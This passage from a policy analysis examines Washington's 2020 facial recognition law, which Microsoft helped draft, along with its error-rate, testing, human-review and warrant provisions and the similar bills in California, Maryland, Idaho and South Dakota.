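Nguyen was a program manager at Microsoft while he served in the Senate. Wired reported in *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* that he sat among the legislators at the first hearing, in January 2020, while Ryan Harkins, Microsoft's senior director of public policy, testified for Nguyen's bill. The technology publication OneZero headlined its criticism *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington's Facial Recognition Law*.

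Nguyen worked for Microsoft, which was a real conflict of interest, and one clause in *Senate Bill 6280* (2020), as he introduced it, looks very much like a vendor's work. If independent tests found unfair differences between groups, the vendor would have had to respond only if the vendor itself, "acting reasonably", judged the tests valid. The final law left that clause out. Nguyen was not simply acting for Microsoft, since in 2019 he had co-sponsored the moratorium that the company opposed.

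Nguyen and a Microsoft representative were the only people to testify in favor of the bill at the Senate committee hearing, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020), and the same was true at the main House hearing. The ACLU of Washington and the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs opposed the bill at both hearings, for what Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* called "essentially opposite reasons". The ACLU wanted a moratorium, while others complained that the bill would make it harder for the police to enforce the law. Opposition from both sides suggests that the bill would have some effect on policing, though it does not prove that the bill struck the right balance.

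In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, Smith called the 2020 law a "significant breakthrough" and the first anywhere devoted exclusively to safeguards for facial recognition. He predicted it would speed up the market's response to bias.

### What an agency must do

The law took effect on 1 July 2021. An agency that wants to use facial recognition has to go through these steps:

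1. It files a notice of intent, stating its purpose, with the body that oversees it. For a city this is the council, and for a state agency it is the Technology Services Board.
2. It drafts an accountability report. This names the product and vendor, explains what the software will help decide, and sets out who may use it, how long the agency will keep the data, how often false matches occur and what the effects on civil liberties could be.
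3. It takes public comments and holds at least three community consultation meetings.
4. It publishes the final report at least 90 days before putting the system into use.
5. It updates the report every two years, and goes back to the public before using the system for a new purpose.

The agency has to "consider" public input, but nobody has to approve the report. A council that objects to the report would have to stop the project another way, such as through the budget. Nguyen's draft had also required annual compliance reports, but the final law dropped that requirement.

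The chapter does not cover the Department of Licensing's checks for people who hold licenses under more than one name, systems that federal rules require, or identity checks on travelers that an agency carries out with a federal partner at airports and seaports. Agencies with a contract in force on 1 July 2021 could skip the notice and report until they renewed or extended the contract.

### The one percent threshold

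The accountability report must explain how the agency will deal with error rates, "determined independently", of more than one percent. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 faces once each, none of these people are in the gallery, and 1 percent of the searches produce a false match. The software will wrongly match 100 people, but the agency does not have to explain what it will do about them because the rate is not above one percent.

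The law does not define an error rate, and the definition makes a large difference. If 1 percent is instead the chance of a false match each time the software compares two faces, a search of a 1,000-person gallery has a 1 − 0.99^1000 chance of producing at least one false match, assuming independent comparisons. That is over 99.99 percent, so the software would wrongly match nearly all 10,000 people.

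The overall rate can also be low when the rate for one group is high. If 9,000 of the 10,000 people have a false match rate of 0.5 percent and the other 1,000 have a rate of 5 percent, the software wrongly matches 45 people from the larger group and 50 from the smaller one. The overall rate is 0.95 percent, which is under the threshold. An agency whose system exceeds the threshold only has to describe its response and may keep using the system.

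### Testing and human review

The testing rule is better at catching differences between groups. Agencies must require their vendors to provide an API, or something similar, for independent tests. If the tests reveal "material unfair performance differences", the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. Testers must give the vendor their data and methods so that it can reproduce the results. At the House hearing, critics objected that nobody had to approve the plan and that nothing would happen if it failed. The final law addresses neither objection. Others wanted to let small developers rely on NIST's tests instead, but the legislature did not agree.

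An agency must also test the system in working conditions before using it for decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. Those decisions must then undergo meaningful human review by a trained person with the authority to change them. Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* pointed out that this rule allows an agency to use facial recognition to deny someone food or water, as long as a reviewer is in place.

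The ACLU of Washington objected that human reviewers have their own biases and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer over one's own judgment. Such deference can lead to errors like the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant although the suspect in the footage was not. Her case alone cannot establish whether the cause was deference to the software or ordinary carelessness, but it does show that having people in the process is not enough. The law requires training on the software's limitations, which may help, but it does not require reviewers to look at any evidence besides the match or to reach a view before seeing the software's result.

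### Police use

In criminal investigations, the law bars police from using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for an arrest or a search warrant. This rule protects against automation bias better than a second look at the same two photographs does, but it can still fail. A witness who picks the software's candidate out of a photo lineup may only be confirming that the two people look alike. The law also adds to prosecutors' disclosure duties by requiring agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition on them.

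Smith's 2018 proposal required a court order only for ongoing surveillance of a specified person. Except in an emergency, the law requires a warrant for such surveillance, for identifying people in real time or close to it, and for persistent tracking. Persistent tracking means following an unidentified person's face and either keeping the template for more than 48 hours or linking it to data that could reveal who the person is. A court can also authorize any of these uses, without a warrant, to find a missing person or identify a dead one.

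The rule on real-time identification closes much of the gap in Smith's proposal that had worried the ACLU most. The ACLU still maintained that agencies could scan whole crowds at football stadiums without restriction. That looks wrong for live scans against a list of named people, which count as real-time identification, but it is closer to the truth for recordings. Police can run a face from last week's footage through a gallery without a warrant, or even suspicion of a crime, as long as they do not go on to track the person. They may not choose people for this because of their religion, politics or attendance at a lawful event.

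The final law is in some respects looser than Nguyen's draft, which allowed ongoing surveillance only for serious crimes and required agencies that started it in an emergency to get a warrant within 48 hours. Neither condition is in the law, although Washington Senate Democrats still mentioned the limit to serious crimes in their announcement on the day of the signing.

### What the law has produced

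The Technology Services Board must post the notices and reports that state agencies file, and Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the state's technology agency, still had a web page for them in April 2026. As the law required, WaTech filed its own notice before buying anything. In *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, William Kehoe, the agency's director, announced that a new login system for state services might offer facial recognition or voiceprints as an option (Kehoe, 2023). He promised to follow the law's other steps if WaTech decided to go ahead with facial recognition.

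Accountability reports are harder to find. There may be few because old contracts are exempt until renewal, or because agencies decided that the software was not worth three public meetings, which supporters of the law could fairly count as a success. Agencies may also be ignoring the law, since it has no penalties of its own. The state's page can't show which explanation applies to the police, because local departments file with their own city or county and judges report surveillance warrants to the administrator for the courts.

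Local governments can set stricter rules because the law has no preemption clause. The council of King County, which includes Seattle, voted unanimously to ban facial recognition, according to the Kent Reporter's *King County Council approves facial recognition technology ban*.

Washington now also has a stricter rule for companies than either of Carlyle's bills contained. According to WaTech's 2023 training slides, the state's My Health My Data Act covers biometric data, including images of faces from which software can extract a template. Consent under the act must be voluntary, specific and opt-in, and people can sue.

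## California and the other states that took up similar bills

While Washington was considering SB 6280, legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota introduced bills that repeated much of its text. Unlike SB 6280, these bills covered companies as well as government agencies. All four failed, though California's got the furthest and was by far the most disputed.

### California's AB 2261

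Ed Chau, a Democratic assemblymember from Los Angeles County, introduced AB 2261 on 14 February 2020. His 2019 bill, which stalled in the Senate, would only have required businesses using facial recognition to post a sign at each entrance. The new bill would have been the first law in the country to regulate the technology comprehensively in both the public and private sectors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2261* (2020), an analysis for the hearing on 5 May.

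Much of the bill resembled earlier proposals. It would have required suppliers to offer an API "or other technical capability" for independent testing, trained people to review decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and agencies to publish an accountability report 90 days before using a system. Police would have needed a warrant for ongoing surveillance, although in an emergency they could have started first and obtained one within 48 hours. The bill defined an emergency in Smith's words from 2018. Like the Washington texts, it let outsiders conduct tests but left out Smith's word "publish".

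The biggest departure from Smith's post was on consent. A business would have needed a person's agreement before enrolling them, and a sign would no longer have been enough. People would also have been able to ask whether a business had enrolled them, withdraw their consent and have their templates deleted.

This protection covered only people whom a business enrolled by adding their templates to its gallery. A shop that compares every customer with a list of suspected thieves, and keeps nothing from the scan, has not enrolled those customers. On a plain reading of the bill, the shop would only have had to post a sign.

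Chau chaired the committee that heard the bill, and he agreed to substantial amendments with its staff.

| | AB 2261 as introduced | After the May 2020 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| People who refuse to enroll | No protection against losing service | A business must still serve them, unless enrollment is "directly necessary" for the service |
| Enrollment without consent, for security | Reasonable suspicion of criminal activity | Probable cause to suspect a serious criminal offense |
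| Human reviewer | Has authority to alter the decision | Is responsible for making the decision |
| Independent testing | Supplier opens its product to testers | Supplier may submit its deployed algorithms to NIST instead |
| State audits of agencies | None | Every two years, by the State Auditor |
| City and county rules | Overridden | Left in force |

Most of these changes made the bill stricter. The ban on refusing service partly addressed the problem of the neighborhood with one grocery store, and the new definition of human review made it harder for a reviewer to approve whatever the software suggested. The testing amendment, however, was a concession to industry. It required suppliers to send NIST the algorithms they had deployed rather than prototypes, but it seems to have let them satisfy the rule without opening their products to anyone else, so a researcher like Buolamwini might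 have had no right of access.

San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley had already banned government or police use of facial recognition. The bill as introduced would have overridden those bans, so removing its preemption clause mattered most to these cities.

### One supporter and a long list of opponents

Microsoft was the bill's only registered supporter. It called the bill "a thoughtful approach" and argued that government had to set rules that would preserve the technology's benefits while protecting privacy and freedom of expression. The California State Sheriffs' Association and a coalition of more than 40 civil rights organizations opposed the bill. The Los Angeles Police Protective League opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

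Chau made his own case in CalMatters' *Facial recognition regulation*. He described a California officer who ran a missing child's photograph through facial recognition, found her in online sex advertisements and helped rescue her from traffickers. But he also worried about uncontrolled private use. When the ACLU asked 20 large store operators whether they used facial recognition, one said yes, one said no, and 18 refused to answer. City bans on government use did not apply to those stores, and Chau thought a "checkerboard" of local bans would leave most Californians unprotected.

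The coalition had already argued, in ACLU of Northern California's *Oppose AB 2261 As Amended May 12, 2020* (2020), that the amendments did not fix the bill. It objected that each business would decide for itself when enrollment was "directly necessary", and that shop employees would have to apply probable cause, a standard meant for the police. It also thought the bill would encourage secret blacklists. It cited a San Diego program as evidence that the technology was not worth the risk, noting that more than two dozen police agencies had ended the program in January 2020 after seven years without a documented arrest or prosecution. The agencies may not have ended it only because of the poor results, since California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition with police body cameras had taken effect that month.

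Thirty-eight scholars, including Buolamwini and Luke Stark of Microsoft Research, had opposed the original bill in a letter published by the ACLU of Northern California (2020). They complained that a business could use the technology in public "with little more than a posted sign". This complaint overlooks the consent rule for enrollment, but it fairly describes what would happen to everyone else who walked past the camera. The scholars also noticed that the police could identify anyone without a warrant as long as they did not then track the person, the same gap Public Knowledge had found in Smith's proposal.

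Another opponent, also writing in CalMatters, warned about banks and insurers that judge people by their facial expressions. AB 2261 would have done little to permit or prevent that, because it covered software that recognizes or tracks people, not software that only interprets their faces.

California had few rules on private facial recognition, so in most cases businesses could already scan people and turn them away. Opponents often wrote as if the bill would give businesses this power. Their better argument was that a weak law would make the practice look legitimate and reduce the pressure on legislators to pass a strong one. How convincing this prediction is depends on whether a strong law was likely, which was at least plausible in California, where three cities had already passed bans.

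The privacy committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 3. According to Plural Policy's *AB 2261*, the Appropriations Committee then held the bill on 3 June, ending its progress. HuffPost linked the defeat to the nationwide protests against racism and police violence, but the committee also had budgetary reasons to hesitate. The coalition, whose members wanted more oversight of the police, had urged it to consider the cost of the new audits. On 11 June, Microsoft announced its own pledge on police sales.

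### The same text in Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota

The other three bills were closer to one another than to the amended version of AB 2261. Senator Sydnor introduced SB 476, the *Facial Recognition Privacy Protection Act* (2020), in the Maryland General Assembly on 29 January. Senator Kris Langer introduced SB 185, *An Act to regulate the use of facial recognition technology* (2020), in the South Dakota Legislature on 6 February. A House committee introduced House Bill 492, the *Facial Recognition Technology Act* (2020), in the Idaho Legislature on 11 February.

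All three bills required opt-in consent for enrollment, except for people whom a business reasonably suspected of crimes such as shoplifting. They also required accountability reports and human review, and left enforcement against companies to the attorney general. In effect, they combined the rules that Washington had split between SB 6280 and SB 6281.

A clause in Nguyen's draft of SB 6280 is especially good evidence that the bills had a common source. It let a vendor, "acting reasonably", decide whether an unfavorable test was valid. The Idaho and South Dakota bills both have a vendor that, "acting reasonably, determines that the methodology and results of that testing are valid", and Maryland's changes only a few words. Legislators in four states are very unlikely to have written that clause independently. The Idaho bill also refers to the wrong section for the training of human reviewers,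 an easy mistake to make when renumbering somebody else's draft.

The three bills resemble the early Washington draft more than the law that Washington passed. They limit ongoing surveillance to serious crimes and require a warrant within 48 hours of an emergency, two conditions that the final law dropped. They also omit the word "publish" from the testing rule, so the 2018 post was probably not their immediate source. But they keep the post's definition of an emergency, and they fairly clearly derive from the post by way of the Washington draft.

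None of the bills in South Dakota, Idaho or Maryland passed. LegiScan's *SD SB185* (2020) records that Langer withdrew the South Dakota bill after 13 days. LegiScan's *ID H0492* (2020) shows that Idaho's bill went to committee on 12 February and did not advance. Maryland's SB 476 died in committee, and the hearing for its House companion, HB 1578, was canceled in March.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2020) estimated that Maryland's bill would cost about $255,000 in the first year, mostly for three new employees and reprogramming. Much of the work would come from reporting how police used a state system that compares photographs of unidentified people with driver's license pictures, inmate records and mugshots. Police had used that system to identify the suspect in the Capital Gazette newspaper shooting, which killed five people. The bill would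 still have let police run such searches without a warrant.

In Idaho the criticism came instead from a free-market group that scores bills partly on how much they regulate business. Writing for the group in *House Bill 492*, Miller (2020) rated the bill minus five. The Tenth Amendment Center (2020), which campaigns against federal power, welcomed it as a limit on police scanning of crowds. That overstated the bill's reach, because it restricted tracking a specified person and expressly excluded a single attempt to recognize someone. The Center opposed California's AB 2261 a few months later. It may have thought that a weak law would be an improvement in Idaho but a setback in California, where city bans were already in place.

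### Who asked whom

Microsoft helped spread the text of Washington's bill to other states. ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes how Idaho state representative Britt Raybould asked Microsoft for a draft of the Washington bill and used it as the starting point for Idaho's. The ACLU of Hawaii told the Journal that a Microsoft lobbyist had circulated a draft in Hawaii in late 2019. If the ACLU is right, Microsoft was distributing the bill there before Nguyen introduced it in Washington as SB 6280 in January 2020. Hawaii's legislators turned to a moratorium on government use instead.

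Shared wording doesn't establish who persuaded whom. Raybould, for example, approached Microsoft. A legislator with a small staff may borrow a draft because it saves months of work, and may disagree with its author about what should happen next. Five days after introducing SB 476, Sydnor introduced a one-year moratorium that would have covered private users as well as government (Maryland General Assembly, *Facial Recognition Services*, 2020). He was evidently willing to sponsor Microsoft's kind of bill while still pursuing a moratorium, which Microsoft opposed.

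Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology saw the bills' similarity as evidence of industry influence, and told Quartz that technology companies could steer the conversation by "getting out ahead of calls for bans". The preemption clauses are the best evidence for this view. The Idaho bill "supersedes and preempts laws, ordinances, regulations, or the equivalent adopted by" local governments, Maryland's uses almost the same wording, and AB 2261 had a similar clause until May. A company that only wanted minimum standards would not need to stop a city from going further. Biometric Update reported that Smith had also declined to support a moratorium on police use when Buolamwini asked him about it at Davos in January 2019.

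Microsoft's defenders can point out that the text had become stricter since 2018. Opt-in consent burdened Microsoft's customers, and a company interested only in blocking regulation would not have offered it. The analysis that reported the end of preemption still listed Microsoft as a supporter of AB 2261, though Microsoft may have written its letter with the earlier version in mind. Smith called the Washington law "an early and important model", and the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Commends New Washington State Facial Recognition Law* likewise recommended it to other states as "balanced".

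Both accounts are probably right. Microsoft wanted binding rules, as Smith had been saying since 2018, and it wanted those rules to still let it sell facial recognition. Those goals conflict only where a ban is a realistic option, which explains why the same text looked like progress to some people in Boise and a threat to activists in Oakland.

### What later laws borrowed

Colorado's SB 22-113, enacted in 2022, is the later law that most resembles Washington's. *Consumer Privacy and Facial Recognition Technology* (Sherley, 2024), a survey for a Montana legislative committee, describes the two laws in nearly the same terms. An agency in either state must file "a notice of intent" and "specify a purpose". In both states, local agencies file with their council or a similar body, and state agencies file with a technology office.

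Smith's post has nothing like this device. The Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota bills also lack it, so it was probably not in the draft that Microsoft circulated. Colorado seems to have borrowed from the law Washington enacted, including at least one part that legislators had added. The post therefore influenced Colorado's text indirectly at most, and there is no public record of Microsoft supplying that text as it did Idaho's.

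Maryland reused its failed bill, SB 476, before abandoning it. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 587*, from 2021, again required an accountability report and kept SB 476's exact definition of enrolling, the process by which a service "creates a facial template from one or more images of an individual". The Minnesota Legislature's *SF4247*, from the same period, has the same definition with "consumer" in place of "individual".

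The law Maryland finally passed in 2024 instead lets police use facial recognition to investigate only listed crimes, including crimes of violence, human trafficking, stalking and hate crimes, according to the Security Industry Association's *Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). This limit applies even to a single search of a single photograph, which Smith's warrant rule left unrestricted. The list is rather broad, since it also includes criminal acts that pose "a substantial and ongoing threat" to public safety or national security. The legislature passed the bill unanimously, and its main provisions took effect that October. Maryland had also adopted a narrow consent rule in 2020, which requires employers to get a signed waiver before using certain facial recognition services in a job interview.

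In 2021 Virginia prohibited local and campus police from using facial recognition unless a statute authorized it. In 2022 it authorized certain uses, with rules on training, record-keeping and reporting. Washington's law also has training and reporting rules, but these are common in police legislation, so the similarity does not show that Virginia copied them. Unlike Washington, Virginia made police stop using the technology until the legislature permitted it, which is what the ACLU had wanted in Washington. Virginia's legislature gave that permission within about a year.

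Other states went their own way:

- Vermont banned police use in 2020, and later allowed it for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children.
- Massachusetts barred public agencies other than the Registry of Motor Vehicles from using it, but let police ask the Registry for searches.
- Utah made its Department of Public Safety the only state agency that may run a system, and police send their requests there.
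- Alabama prohibited police from using a match as the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause. Washington has a similar rule on probable cause, which was not in Smith's post either.

California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. AB 2261 would have put permanent rules in place by then, but its opponents probably would not have accepted them as a replacement. As of 2026, the states have no common model and there is no national law. In Washington, for example, a detective can search a gallery for a match to a suspected shoplifter's photograph without a warrant, but in Maryland shoplifting alone would not normally be among the crimes for which police may run such a search.
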